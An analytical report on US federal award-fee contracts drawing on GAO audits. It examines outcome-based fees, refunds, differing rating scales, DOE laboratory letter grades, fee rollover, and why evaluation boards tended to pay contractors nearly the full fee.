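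The same regulations call for contracting officers to keep subfactors to a minimum, but they also reserve part of the score for specific criteria. Where a plan has explicit weights, cost control must count for at least 25 percent. Another 10 percent of the fee must depend on the contractor's subcontracting plan, which mainly concerns its use of small businesses. Congress and the public may have good reasons to want small businesses included, but a contractor can fully meet that goal even if its spacecraft fails.

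### Contracts that paid for results

When the Missile Defense Agency restructured the Airborne Laser program, it rewrote the award-fee plan so that the entire fee depended on one demonstration. The board could not offset a failure with high scores for management. The new plan made the fee match the result, but it did not produce the demonstration. An outcome criterion is useful because it can stop a customer from paying for something it did not get, even if the prospect of payment does nothing to make the technology work.

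The agency's contract for Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a ground-based system for shooting down missiles, combined both approaches. When GAO described it in 2005, the contract had an ordinary award-fee pool of more than $524 million, which officials distributed by judgment, and a special pool of $50 million for flight tests. If one of the first two test flights succeeded, the contractor would receive $25 million. If the missile missed its target, the contractor would give the government a credit of $15 million against its costs. The first flight had not yet taken place, so GAO could not yet report what the terms achieved.

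The THAAD terms differ from most award fees because the contractor could lose money it already had. It gained $25 million for a hit and lost $15 million for a miss. Counting only these payments, the company would expect to make money on a single flight if the chance of success were above 37.5 percent, since 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. The special pool was only about 9 percent of all the award fee on the contract, so most of the contractor's possible profit still depended on the board's opinion.

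The Joint Strike Fighter program changed its criteria some time after the 2005 audit criticized it. According to GAO, the program introduced formulas for software performance, cost control and the aircraft's usefulness in combat, and tied about 30 percent of the total fee pool to them. The contractor consistently scored lower in these areas than it had under the vaguer criteria, and the program paid almost $29 million less in under two years.

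GAO concluded that the program could now assess the contractor more accurately. This is the most likely explanation, although the work may also have gotten worse, or the formulas may have set a higher standard than the old criteria. The saving is fee that the government kept, and it does not show that the aircraft arrived sooner or worked better.

Another missile defense program avoided paying $39 million for events that did not happen within the specified time. Together with the fighter's $29 million, this comes to about $68 million. In its 2009 review, GAO estimated that clearer criteria would save the same amount across all 50 defense contracts. These two contracts therefore seem to account for nearly all of the saving, and clearer criteria apparently made little measurable difference to fees on the other 48.

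Award fees were meant for work without objective targets. A program office that can specify a test and a date has such a target and could use an incentive fee instead. Contracting officers and program managers at all five agencies told GAO that they wanted to keep part of the fee for judging how the contractor found and dealt with problems, and to attach specific sums to measurable targets. The FAR allowed this, but GAO found no guidance on how to balance the judgment-based and target-based parts.

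Numerical targets are less reliable when the contractor supplies the numbers. Missile defense contractors, for example, reported their own cost and schedule performance to the program office every month. NASA forbids its centers to tie the evaluation of cost control directly to standard measures of this kind, such as the ratio of planned to actual cost. It gives no reason with the rule, but a contractor whose profit depended on such reports would have a motive to make them look better, which is harder to do with the results of a missile test.

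### Fee that the customer can take back

An agency can also pay fees as the work proceeds and reserve the right to recover them. GAO found an award-fee plan for an intercontinental ballistic missile program that let officials reclaim fees from earlier periods if costs later overran or if they discovered deficiencies after paying. This addresses the satellite problem described above, because a contractor that earned fees for high testing scores could lose them if the tested part later failed. GAO did not report whether officials ever used the clause.

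NASA's general rules take a similar approach. Each evaluation of a service contract is final, since officials can judge a service as the contractor provides it. For hardware and other end items, only the last evaluation is final. The earlier ones give the contractor feedback and determine interim payments, and at the end officials reconsider the entire fee pool based on the finished product.

NASA limits each interim payment to the interim score or 80 percent of the fee allocated to the period, whichever is lower. Consider again a $100 million pool spread over ten equal periods. A contractor that scores 93 every time receives $8 million per period, or $80 million by the end. The remaining payment depends on the final evaluation:

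- With a final score of 93, the contractor has earned $93 million, so NASA pays another $13 million.
- With a final score of 60, it has earned $60 million and must refund $20 million.
- With a final score below 50, which NASA rates as unsatisfactory, it has earned nothing and must refund all $80 million.

This arrangement gives the contractor steady income and leaves the whole fee at risk until delivery. It also demands a lot of the official who has to ask for a refund. If the final score differs from the average interim score by eight points, another senior official must review the decision and agree to it. The rule applies to increases as well as cuts, and a sudden change in the assessment of ten years of work probably deserves a second look. But an official who finds a badly flawed product after years of scores in the nineties has to explain the earlier scores as well as the new one.

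NASA does not appear to have made much use of refunds on its large hardware contracts. It paid more than 95 percent of the fee on both end-item contracts that had finished by the time of the 2007 audit, despite their overruns. These contracts are imperfect evidence because they dated from 1992 and 1993, before NASA introduced much of its current policy.

By 2007, NASA also required a separate performance incentive on most hardware contracts worth more than $25 million. According to GAO, the contract set a measurable level of performance for the hardware. A contractor that just met the level kept its award fee, and one that exceeded it could earn more. If the hardware fell short, the contractor had to give back some or all of the award fee. NASA could therefore recover fees based on measured performance without the board having to admit that its earlier evaluation was mistaken.

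### What it costs to wait for outcomes

Many important outcomes appear years after the work that caused them. By then, the engineers who made a bad design choice and the officials who approved it may have moved on. Withholding the fee until the outcome is known delays the contractor's profit, while paying earlier and seeking refunds depends on someone being willing to ask for them. Neither approach gives the contractor's managers much help with immediate decisions.

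Luck also affects results more than procedures, as it did with some of the space station's delays. On an Army contract for destroying chemical weapons, the contractor missed the target date for one of its performance payments, and the project fell more than a year behind. The Defense Department told GAO that the cause was an unforeseen technical difficulty and that no contract language could have prevented it. *Award fee evaluation factors* tells officials to allow for cost increases outside the contractor's control, such as those caused by a weather delay to a launch. That is fair to the contractor, but someone then has to judge which causes were outside its control, and outcome criteria were supposed to replace that kind of judgment.

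The customer can be one of those causes. A Navy program for detecting mines from the air stopped offering its contractor money for on-time delivery after the government caused delays. Other companies can also affect the result. GAO reported that Boeing, the main contractor on the Airborne Laser, did about 35 percent of the work, with Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin as partners. Programs sometimes responded by rewarding cooperation directly. When the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network for sharing radar data between ships, at first failed to work properly with other systems, the program added criteria for how well the network integrated with the Aegis destroyer.

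When the fee depends on a single deadline, it gives the contractor no reason to hurry once the contractor knows it will miss the date. The agency could divide the money among several smaller results so that the contractor always has something left to earn, but dividing it too far would again produce a long list of items worth very little each.

Finally, the customer can change the target. In May 2004, seven months before the Airborne Laser's deadline, the Defense Department restructured the contract again. It extended the work from June 2005 to December 2008 and raised the ceiling on the contractor's reimbursable costs from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion. The contractor lost the $73.6 million fee, but the increase in the ceiling was more than 20 times that amount.

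By May 2007 the contractor had again failed to finish a key stage of the work on time, and the agency postponed the laser's missile shoot-down demonstration until August 2009. The agency also extended the contract by about a year, raised its ceiling by another $253 million, and let the contractor set a new baseline for part of the work. In its 2008 review of missile defense, GAO reported that the contractor then finished fiscal year 2007 $3.7 million under its planned cost, with $24.2 million more work done than scheduled. Over the life of the contract, it was $74.2 million over cost and $25.8 million behind schedule. The agency had sensible reasons to revise a plan that nobody could meet, but a board that looked only at that year's figures would have seen a contractor ahead of schedule and under budget.

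## How ratings were converted into payments

Award-fee plans usually attach a word or a letter to the board's score, such as "satisfactory" or "B+", and give each one a definition and a fee range. The board picks the definition that fits the contractor's work, and the range limits what the fee-determining official can pay.

The most important number on such a scale is the share paid for work that merely meets the contract, because the agency has only the remainder to reward better work. If adequate work earns 50 percent of a $10 million pool, a contractor can gain up to $5 million more by doing excellent work, compared with up to $900,000 if adequate work earns 91 percent. The government reimburses the cost of the extra effort either way, but the company still has to put its best engineers on this job instead of another, and it may not do that for $900,000.

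### Different scales for the same word

Before 2007, defense programs largely wrote their own scales. In its 2005 sample, GAO found 53 contracts that paid some fee for a middle rating, which their plans called acceptable, average, expected, good or satisfactory, and these contracts used 40 different fee ranges for it. Under some plans, a contractor could get the middle rating without meeting all the contract's minimum requirements, and some contracts also paid for "marginal" work, one step lower. Officials on an estimated 95 percent of award-fee contracts still thought their rating descriptions were detailed enough to tell the categories apart. They may have been right about their own contracts, but an outsider could hardly compare a "satisfactory" rating on one contract with the same rating on another.

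In April 2007 the Defense Department recommended a single scale.

| Rating | What the contractor had to do | Share of fee |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | Meet the basic requirements and at least 90 percent of the plan's criteria | 90 to 100 percent |
| Excellent | Meet the basic requirements and at least 75 percent of the criteria | 75 to 90 percent |
| Good | Meet the basic requirements and at least 50 percent of the criteria | 50 to 75 percent |
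| Satisfactory | Meet the basic requirements | At most 50 percent |
| Unsatisfactory | Fail to meet the basic requirements | Nothing |

A contractor was rated "outstanding" if it met the criteria in the award-fee plan, so its fee depended heavily on how demanding those criteria were. If a program office copied them from the contract's requirements, a contractor that only met those requirements would qualify for nearly the whole fee.

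In 2009, the FAR adopted a government-wide scale that is stricter on this point. According to Nextgov's *A new way to assess contractors* (2009), a contractor that exceeds almost all of its preset objectives is rated "excellent" and earns 91 to 100 percent of the available fee. One that exceeds many of them is "very good" (76 to 90 percent), and one that exceeds some is "good" (51 to 75 percent). A contractor that meets the criteria overall is "satisfactory" and earns at most 50 percent, and one that fails to meet them earns nothing.

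NASA already had a uniform scale, which it had introduced because its centers were evaluating contractors inconsistently. Under its 2001 guide, "satisfactory" work earned 61 to 70 percent of the fee, "good" work 71 to 80, "very good" 81 to 90 and "excellent" 91 to 100. A score below 61 earned nothing. GAO noticed that the guide placed adequate work in two categories. The guide defined "satisfactory" as meeting or slightly exceeding minimum acceptable standards, but it also advised that a contractor that satisfactorily met its commitments would generally be "good". The same work could therefore earn anything from 61 to 80 percent, depending on which passage evaluators followed.

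Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services knew of no departmental guidance on award fees. The department's divisions wrote scales that paid between 35 and 80 percent for satisfactory work.

### The price of an adequate half-year

Suppose a contractor does adequate work for six months, with $10 million of award fee available, and the board gives it the plan's rating for such work. The scales GAO described would produce the following fees.

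| Scale | Rating | Fee for the half-year | Left to reward better work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Medicare services contract | Satisfactory | Nothing | $10 million |
| An animal-care contract at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases | Satisfactory | $3.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Defense Department, 2007 | Satisfactory | Up to $5 million | At least $5 million |
| NASA, 2001 guide | Satisfactory | $6.1 million to $7 million | At least $3 million |
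| NASA, same guide, on the other reading | Good | $7.1 million to $8 million | At least $2 million |
| A contract for maintaining a Medicare claims system | Satisfactory | $7 million to $7.9 million | At least $2.1 million |
| A Missile Defense Agency contract | Satisfactory | Up to $8.4 million | At least $1.6 million |
| Energy Department, Office of Science | B+ | $9.1 million | $0.9 million |

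The Missile Defense Agency contract was even more generous than the table shows. The agency signed it in December 2007, four months after the Defense Department's new guidance took effect, and defined "satisfactory" as meeting most of the contract's requirements. A contractor that met all of them could also earn part of the remaining $1.6 million.

The scales also differed in how much contractors could earn for poor work. Under the Defense Department and NASA scales, they earned nothing. On the Medicare claims system, a contractor could receive up to 49 percent of the fee for unsatisfactory work and 50 to 69 percent for marginal work. A National Cancer Institute contract allowed up to 59 percent for work that failed to meet customer requirements. The claims contractor could earn a larger share of its fee for unsatisfactory work than the animal-care contractor could for satisfactory work,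 though both worked for the same department. These low ranges probably mattered less in practice than the generous middle ones, since the department usually paid nearly all of the fee.

The drawback of paying nothing for failure is that a one-point difference in score, which no board can reliably judge, can decide most of the fee. On NASA's older scale, a score of 60 earned nothing from a $10 million pool, while a score of 61 earned $6.1 million. Each point above 61 added only $100,000.

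NASA has since lowered the minimum score that earns a fee. *1816.405-275 Award fee evaluation rating*, a section of the agency's purchasing regulations, requires boards to use the FAR's words, sets "satisfactory" at exactly 50, and allows no fee for anything lower. A score of 55, which used to earn nothing, can now earn 55 percent of the available fee, and a score of 75 earns the same as before. The new scale saves money only if boards score adequate work lower than they used to.

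### Letter grades at the Office of Science

The Energy Department's Office of Science oversees ten national laboratories run by contractors. In 2007 it replaced ratings such as "satisfactory" and "excellent" with letter grades and numerical scores. The office's *Office of Science Laboratory Performance Appraisal Process*, a page archived in 2009, gives the same boundaries between letter grades as the fiscal year 2026 plan for Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory near Chicago. That plan is in the Department of Energy's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2025).

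Evaluators give the laboratory one score for science and technology and another for management and operations. The first sets a percentage of the fee, and the second can only reduce it:

fee earned = science percentage × operations multiplier

| Grade | Score | Science percentage | Operations multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 4.1 to 4.3 | 100% | 100% |
| A | 3.8 to 4.0 | 97% | 100% |
| A- | 3.5 to 3.7 | 94% | 100% |
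| B+ | 3.1 to 3.4 | 91% | 100% |
| B | 2.8 to 3.0 | 88% | 95% |
| B- | 2.5 to 2.7 | 85% | 90% |
| C+ | 2.1 to 2.4 | 75% | 85% |
| C | 1.8 to 2.0 | 50% | 75% |
| C- | 1.1 to 1.7 | 0% | 60% |
| D or F | 1.0 or less | 0% | 0% |

A B+ means that the laboratory met expectations, and a contractor with a B+ on both sides earns 91 percent of the available fee. A B means that it fell short, and a B on both sides earns 0.88 × 0.95, or about 84 percent. A C on both sides earns 0.50 × 0.75, or about 38 percent. GAO criticized these percentages in 2009, but the fee table has apparently not changed since.

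Because the operations multiplier stops at 100 percent, an A+ for running the laboratory safely and efficiently is worth no more than a B+. The penalty for running it badly is also mild at first. Safety, health and environmental protection carries 30 percent of the initial operations score, and a separate leadership grade then supplies a quarter of the final one. Suppose a laboratory scores 3.3 on everything except safety, where it scores zero:

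0.75 × (0.70 × 3.3 + 0.30 × 0) + 0.25 × 3.3 = 2.56

This rounds to 2.6, a B-, for which the multiplier is 90 percent. On a $10 million pool, the formula alone cuts the fee by only a tenth, from $9.1 million to $8.19 million. The contracting officer can deduct more for a safety failure, and probably would after a disaster.

The DOE Office of Science defends its grading by saying that it deliberately set very high expectations for a B+. In its view, a lower grade shows room for improvement and is not necessarily unsatisfactory. If so, a B+ would resemble "excellent" at other agencies, and 91 percent would be an ordinary payment for it. The Fermilab plan makes the same assumption when it converts scores into FAR ratings, counting a science score of 3.1 or more as "excellent", a B or B- as "very good", and a C as "satisfactory". Under the FAR, however, a "very good" contractor has exceeded many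 of its objectives, while a laboratory with a B has missed the office's expectations. Both descriptions can fit the same laboratory only if those expectations are well above what the contract requires.

In 2009 the office's contracting officers disagreed about what a contractor had to do to meet expectations. Some told GAO that satisfactory performance was enough, and others required exceptional work. The office meets at the end of each year to compare proposed grades across all ten laboratories. These meetings should help make the standard consistent, but they are less useful for showing outsiders how high it is.

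The office's better defense is that good grades can also lengthen the contract. Fermilab's operator has a five-year term and can earn up to 15 more years. After an initial period with slightly different rules, it must get at least an A- in science and a B+ in operations to earn each additional year. Moving from a B+ to an A- in science adds only three percentage points of fee, but it can also secure another year of running the laboratory. The office also publishes the grades for each performance goal. The contractor therefore stands to gain more than the 9 percent of fee left above a B+. In October 2025 the Department of Energy made the extra years easier to earn by dropping a requirement for minimum grades on each goal, so high marks elsewhere in operations can now offset a C+ in safety.

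The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the same department responsible for nuclear weapons, uses the FAR's ratings instead. Under NNSA's *FY 2026 Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan Lawrence Livermore* and *FY 2025 Strategic Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan PanTexas Deterrence LLC*, evaluators give each goal a descriptive rating, then consider the goals together to set an overall rating and fee. Adequate work can earn at most half the fee under this scale, compared with 91 percent at the Office of Science. Yet Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reports mostly "excellent" or "very good" ratings and fees near or above 90 percent. The contractors may have earned these results, but a strict scale lowers payments only when evaluators are willing to use its lower ratings.

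### How evaluators moved the words

A contracting official on one Air Force program, which bought support services for staff stationed overseas, told GAO that the contractor "has to do a pretty bad job" to be rated "good". That rating earned the contractor more than 85 percent of the fee. Over eight evaluation periods on two contracts, the program paid a median of 100 percent, although officials consistently noted in their fee letters that the contractor had room to improve. Cutting the payment for "good" would have changed little on this program, because its evaluators gave that rating only to work they thought was bad.

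A contractor maintaining aircraft for Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, switched to a more expensive way of disposing of hazardous waste to reduce its own risks, without telling the government. The contract's evaluators called this egregious and a questionable use of taxpayers' money "for parochial interests", but gave the contractor a 70, the lowest score that still earned a fee. They reasoned that eliminating the whole fee over poor communication would ignore the contractor's performance in other areas.

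The reasoning is easier to defend than the result. The lowest score that earned a fee was 70, so the evaluators could not reduce the fee below that score's payment without withholding all of it. A lower paying category would have allowed a smaller payment, but it would also have resembled the payments for marginal work that GAO objected to elsewhere. The program did withhold the entire fee when the contractor did not respond to the areas identified for improvement, rating it marginal in two later periods and paying nothing for either.

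The Missile Defense Agency, NNSA and one Air Force command tried to keep ratings consistent by having a senior executive decide the fees for several contracts and compare results across them. This makes it easier to notice when one program rates performance "good" that another would rate "excellent", though it does not help if all the programs have become more lenient.

### Whether adequate work should earn an award fee

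The Defense Department rejected GAO's advice to pay award fees only for better than satisfactory work. It based its case on a comparison with fixed fees, which were often the alternative. A contractor with a fixed fee receives all of it for adequate work, so by that comparison, paying half of an award fee for adequate work is already strict.

GAO replied that the department might need this flexibility on high-risk work but that it should be the exception. For other work, GAO pointed to the base fee, which an Army handbook described as compensation for the contractor's risk and investment and for the nature of the work. The White House Office of Management and Budget took the same position in its 2007 guidance, advising agencies to set the base fee above zero so that the award fee could promote above-average performance. The Environmental Protection Agency has put the idea into its purchasing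 rules, where *1516.405-271 Limitations* allows a base fee of up to 3 percent of estimated cost but no award fee for satisfactory work.

The contractor in the example spends about $100 million in the half-year, so under GAO's solution an agency could turn $3 million of the $10 million pool into a base fee and keep $7 million for better than satisfactory work. A contractor whose work was adequate would then receive $3 million, compared with up to $5 million under the Defense Department's 2007 scale. Unless the contract provided otherwise, a contractor whose work was unsatisfactory would also receive $3 million, compared with nothing under the 2007 scale.

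An agency can fix this by making the base fee conditional. GAO noted that some programs required contractors to return the base fee after poor work, and NASA pays one only if the final evaluation is at least satisfactory. However, GAO also reported that NASA banned base fees on service contracts at the time of the 2007 audit. On those contracts, a contractor who did adequate work could earn a profit only from the award fee.

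The Defense Department's argument does not hold for fixed-price contracts with an added award fee, because their price already includes a normal profit. Under six of the eight such contracts in the 2005 sample, the government still paid at least half of the award fee for satisfactory work, which the fixed price already covered.

The department's 2007 scale was a compromise that still allowed an award fee for satisfactory work but capped it at half the pool. If the pool was 10 percent of estimated cost, a contractor could earn up to 5 percent for satisfactory work, more than the 3 percent that defense rules allowed as a base fee.

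## Second chances at unearned fee

When a board scores a contractor at 70 and the agency pays $7 million of a $10 million pool, the agency must decide what to do with the other $3 million. According to GAO, it can return the money to the Treasury, where Congress can spend it on something else, or leave it with the program to pay for other work under the same contract. The agency can also use the money itself if the law still allows it to commit the funds. Otherwise, it can roll the money over into a later evaluation period.

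Agencies sometimes move fee from one period to another before the contractor has had a chance to earn it, which GAO calls reallocation. For example, if the government expects to deliver test equipment six months late, the contractor cannot run the tests planned for the next period. Before that period begins, the program can move part of its fee to the following one. Rollover, by contrast, moves fee that the contractor has already tried and failed to earn.

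The distinction matters less when a delay comes to light partway through a period. The contractor may miss a test through no fault of its own, and the program can restore the fee only through rollover or a generous score. Senator Tom Carper, whose subcommittee held a hearing on award fees in 2009, thought rollover was meant for such cases. Federal News Network quoted his complaint that it had become "a rule rather than the exception".

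### How often defense programs used rollover

GAO estimated from its 2005 sample that 52 percent of defense award-fee contracts used rollover (40 to 64 percent, allowing for the margin of error). On those contracts, program offices rolled over fee in 42 percent of evaluation periods. They moved an average of 86 percent of the unearned amount in those periods, and at least 99 percent in about half of them. GAO estimated that the rolled-over fee totaled $669 million (about $500 million to $840 million, allowing for the margin of error).

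In the other 58 percent of periods, contractors got no second chance at the fee they had missed. Across all periods on the 32 sampled contracts that used rollover, program offices rolled over almost $500 million, or 51 percent of the unearned fee. If they had used rollover without regard to how much fee the contractor had missed, the share would have been closer to 36 percent (0.42 × 0.86), so they probably used it more often when the amount was large. Some of this pattern was unavoidable, because there is nothing to roll over when a contractor earns its whole fee.

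The Air Force, Army and Navy had recently advised their programs to use rollover rarely because it could compromise the integrity of the evaluations, but about half of the contracts used it.

### The Joint Strike Fighter's reserve pool

The Joint Strike Fighter program rolled all unearned fee on its development contracts into a reserve pool. It offered this money for goals outside the award-fee plan, such as tracking awards to small businesses and communicating better with partner countries. It also offered reserve money for controlling costs, which the plan already covered. A contractor that lost fee for poor cost control could therefore get another chance to earn the same money by controlling costs better. If the contractor failed again, the program returned the money to the reserve.

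For each contract, GAO calculated the share of fee paid with this formula:

share paid = fee paid / (total fee pool − remaining fee pool)

The remaining pool includes the fee for future periods and any rolled-over fee that the contractor can still earn. If a $100 million pool is divided equally among ten periods and the contractor earns 80 percent of the available fee in each of the first five, it has received $40 million and missed $10 million.

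- Without rollover, $50 million remains, and the share paid is 40 / (100 − 50), or 80 percent.
- If the program puts the missed $10 million in a reserve, $60 million remains, and the share paid is 40 / (100 − 60), or 100 percent.

A contractor that scored only 20 in each period would also come out at 100 percent, because 10 / (100 − 90) equals 1. When a program reserves every unearned dollar, the denominator always equals the fee paid, so any contractor that has earned a fee gets 100 percent. GAO's figure of 100 percent for the fighter's main contractor, on a program with $10.1 billion of cost growth, therefore does not indicate how well the contractor scored.

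GAO chose the formula because the contractor could still earn all of the money. The Defense Department replied that the program office had no obligation to release any of the reserve. If the office had never released it, the contractor would have lost as much as it would have without rollover. GAO treated an uncertain second chance as if the contractor had already succeeded. Counting the whole reserve as lost would have been wrong in the other direction. GAO could have avoided the problem by publishing the contractor's scores and the size of the reserve, but it published neither.

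A reserve ties up money that the government could use for something else, even if the contractor never receives it. According to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*, Congress cut the fighter's budget by almost $65 million in one year because of unpaid fees that the program office had rolled over.

### How much of the penalty remains

Suppose the program office in the opening example rolls over 86 percent of the contractor's unearned $3 million, or $2.58 million. If the contractor later earns 93 percent of that, it recovers about $2.4 million and loses only $0.6 million, a fifth of the apparent penalty. The contractor ends up with 94 percent of the period's fee, even though the board's score is still 70.

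The general formula is:

real loss = unearned fee × (1 − share rolled over × share of that later earned)

The 93 percent is an assumption, because GAO did not separately report how much of the rolled-over fee contractors earned. It is the median share of fee they received in the evaluation periods GAO examined. Under that assumption, the contractor's loss depends on how much of the unearned fee the office rolls over.

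| Share rolled over | Real loss from missing $3 million | Share of the apparent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 100% |
| 51 percent, the average across all periods on contracts that used rollover | $1.58 million | 53% |
| 86 percent, the average when an office chose to use it | $0.60 million | 20% |
| 100 percent, as on the Joint Strike Fighter | $0.21 million | 7% |

A contractor deciding how much effort to make usually cannot be sure of a second chance, so the 51 percent figure is a better guide to its incentives than the 86 percent figure. On that basis, rollover cut the penalty roughly in half. The incentive was probably weaker on the fighter program, which always put the whole unearned amount in its reserve. If a program kept offering all the missed money and the contractor earned 93 percent of it each time, two further attempts would reduce a $3 million loss to about $15,000.

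### Leverage over a contractor that has lost its fee

Defense officials told GAO that rollover helped them keep leverage over contractors. Once a contractor has permanently lost part of a period's fee, the agency can no longer use that money to get the problem fixed. Rolling $2.58 million into the next period's $10 million raises the value of each point from $100,000 to $125,800, and the agency can tie the extra money to correcting the problem.

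The Army made a similar offer on its incentive-fee contract for destroying chemical weapons. After the contractor missed a milestone, the program moved the date back 14 months and offered it a chance to earn 80 percent of the fee. The contractor still lost at least a fifth of the fee for being late, but without the new offer it would have earned nothing for that milestone, however soon it finished.

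The leverage argument for second chances is strongest when a large payment depends on one event, or when the contract is nearly over and little other fee remains. In the middle of a contract, the agency can still use all of the next period's fee as an incentive. It can also change the criteria and weights to concentrate that fee on the problem, without giving the contractor another chance at the money it lost.

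Rollover also creates little leverage if the contractor expects it to continue. If the contractor in the example believes that the office will roll over the next period's unearned fee on the same terms, losing a point in that period costs it about $25,000 in the end, even though each point is nominally worth $125,800. If the office never used rollover, losing a point would cost $100,000. An office that regularly offers second chances therefore weakens the incentive in every period, including those to which it has added money. It gains leverage only if the contractor does not expect another chance, which is hard to arrange on contracts where offices used rollover in 42 percent of periods.

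GAO also objected that rollover made contractors less accountable, and saw it as a sign that programs were reluctant to withhold fees. A partial second chance answers some of these objections. The Department of Defense's *Award Fee Contracts* (2006), a memorandum that made rollover the exception, allowed a contractor to earn only part of the rolled-over fee, even if its later work was excellent. Missing a milestone by a year would reduce the amount by much more than missing it by 30 days. If a contractor could try again for only half of the $3 million, and earned 93 percent of that half, it would still lose $1.6 million. It would also have a reason to finish the late work quickly. The Energy Department adopted a similar approach in 2008.

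### The savings from limiting rollover

In its 2009 audit of the Defense Department, GAO found that only 4 percent of the programs in its sample still used rollover, down from about half of the contracts in its 2005 audit. The two samples are not directly comparable, because the 50 contracts in the later one included 40 active or follow-on contracts from the earlier sample and ten new ones. But the drop is too large for the change in sample to explain.

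Contractors took time to adjust. On one Air Force satellite program, a contractor received no fee for a period because its work was unsatisfactory, then asked in writing to have the $10 million added to the next period. The program refused. GAO expected the program to save $20 million by ending rollover. An Air Force contracting officer told the auditors that the fee-determining official would not let him roll over any of the fee even if he wanted to.

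GAO estimated that limiting rollover would save more than $450 million on eight defense programs between April 2006 and October 2010. Part of this was a forecast, since the audit came out in May 2009. GAO used past data to project what each program would have paid if it had kept using rollover. For fiscal years 2009 and 2010, it also had to estimate the unearned fee, which it did from past averages. The saving would be smaller if contractors worked harder once they had only one chance, or if boards gave higher scores, because less fee would go unearned.

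The estimate also looks high compared with the 2005 figures. The 32 contracts in that sample had rolled over almost $500 million since they began, so saving $450 million on eight programs in four and a half years implies that those programs would have rolled over fees much faster. This is possible if the programs were large and their fee pools were growing, but GAO did not publish the savings for each one. Ending rollover almost certainly saved a lot of money, though the total is uncertain, and GAO did not report whether the contractors' work improved.

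The government spent about $300 billion on contracts with award fees in fiscal years 2004 to 2008. Government Executive's *Just Rewards* (2011) greatly overstated rollover by reporting this total as the amount of second chances at award fees.

### Agencies that continued to allow it

Most agencies could still roll over unearned fees until an interim rule in the Federal Register (2009) prohibited the practice in October of that year. GAO found contracts that allowed rollover at the Departments of Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security. On a defense contract for mobile radios, the contractor had already earned more than $2 million in rolled-over fees, and the program recommended rolling over more.

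The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport security checks, awarded a personnel-services contractor 86 percent of the fee for above-average work, then gave it a second chance to earn all of the remaining 14 percent. This is hard to justify as leverage over a failing contractor. If the contractor earned the rest on its second attempt, it would receive the same total fee as a contractor that scored 100 the first time.

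The agency that runs Medicare put unearned fee from several contracts into separate pools. The fee-determining official could roll over up to 100 percent of it if the agency spent the money within the same contract year, which limited how many times a contractor could try again to earn the fee. The agency had used this provision at least once but had removed it from its latest plans by the time of the 2009 audit.

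NASA had already banned rollover on service contracts. Under *Award fee evaluations*, a section of its purchasing regulations, a contractor on those contracts permanently loses any fee it does not earn. For satellites and other end items, the final evaluation can restore fee that the contractor missed earlier. On a $100 million pool, a contractor that scored 70 in every interim evaluation would have received $70 million. If the finished product then scored 93 in the final evaluation, NASA would pay another $23 million.

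NASA also gives contractors a second chance, but bases it on better evidence about the same work. Under rollover, a contractor could recover the fee for a bad half-year by doing well in the next one, even if the original failure had lasting effects. The contractor also risked nothing in the second attempt, whereas a NASA contractor may have to refund fee it has already received if its finished product disappoints.

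## Why boards scored high and whether the fee changed behaviour

GAO found little sign in 2005 of careless procedure that could explain the high scores. It asked contracting and program officials how they ran their award-fee contracts, and estimated from their answers that 91 percent of the contracts had designated monitors for specific areas of performance. Board members had received training on 88 percent of contracts and monitors on 85 percent, and boards had met as planned on 86 percent. GAO concluded that poor administration did not seem to explain why award fees were generally ineffective.

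But the officials were describing their own work, and auditors who checked the files on other contracts were more critical. Snyder (2001), in *Analysis of Air Force Award Fee and Award Term Contract Implementation*, reviewed a decade of such audits. In 1991, Air Force auditors found that the evaluation process was ineffective on 15 of 17 base-level contracts. On 11 of them, the Air Force had paid award fees without adequate evidence that the contractor had earned them. The auditors also found monitors with potential conflicts of interest, some of whom worked part-time for the company they were evaluating. In 2000, another audit team, apparently unaware of the first audit, found that five of ten locations lacked adequate records to support the fees.

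Most of these were small contracts for services such as base maintenance, but auditors found similar faults in the Titan IV rocket program, which had an $85 million award-fee pool. Between 1990 and 1995 its contractor had large cost increases and delays of up to five years. The board still recommended higher ratings for management and schedule than it had in earlier reviews. The auditors blamed poorly trained monitors, ambiguous criteria, and a board that gave technical performance more weight than the award-fee plan allowed.

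GAO's percentages therefore show that officials took the formal steps, but are weak evidence of how well they carried them out. Poor records cannot fully explain the scores, though, because carelessness alone should have led boards to make about as many mistakes against the contractor as in its favor.

### Starting from 100

In the early 1990s, an Air Force logistics agency found that officials at bases were starting with the whole fee and deducting from it only when they had a reason. Mistakes under this approach would mostly favor the contractor. The agency recommended making contractors earn the fee in every period.

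Snyder interviewed 11 contracting officers, four fee-determining officials and eight people from companies that competed for award-fee contracts, and promised them anonymity. When he asked the contracting officers whether fee decisions started at zero or at 100 percent, a typical reply was "Are you asking what we should do, or what we actually do?" They said officials in practice usually worked down from 100. The fee-determining officials mostly said they started from the board's recommendation, which amounts to much the same thing if the board worked down from 100. Two of the four were handling their first award-fee contract, so they probably depended heavily on the board.

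A board's starting score matters most when the records are thin. Suppose the monitors document six achievements worth eight points each and two failures worth four points each over a half-year. A board that starts at zero and adds points for achievements reaches 48, while one that starts at 100 and subtracts points for failures reaches 92. On a $10 million pool, the difference is $4.4 million, because the first board gives no credit for undocumented work and the second gives full credit. Neither score is right, since the monitors' file never covers all of the work.

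Snyder's interviews concerned fixed-price contracts, mostly for services and maintenance. Their price already includes a profit, so there was little reason to treat the whole award fee as the contractor's by default. Doing so is easier to defend on a cost-plus contract with no base fee, where a contractor that starts at zero has to argue for its entire profit.

### Officials who share the blame

A board from the program office judges a contractor whose problems the office may have helped cause. Gill, the Air Force official who defended those who set the fees, wrote in SpaceNews that contractors earned part of their fee by coping with problems the government had caused. This may be fair, but it also means that a badly run government office can raise its contractor's score by giving the contractor more to cope with.

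A low score can also embarrass the office, since officials who have defended an unrealistic plan before Congress might not want a formal record that the work is going badly. GAO did not show that any board raised a score for this reason. But Walker, the head of GAO, told a House subcommittee in December 2006 that the department had been unwilling to hold its programs or contractors accountable because many programs could not be carried out as planned or kept changing.

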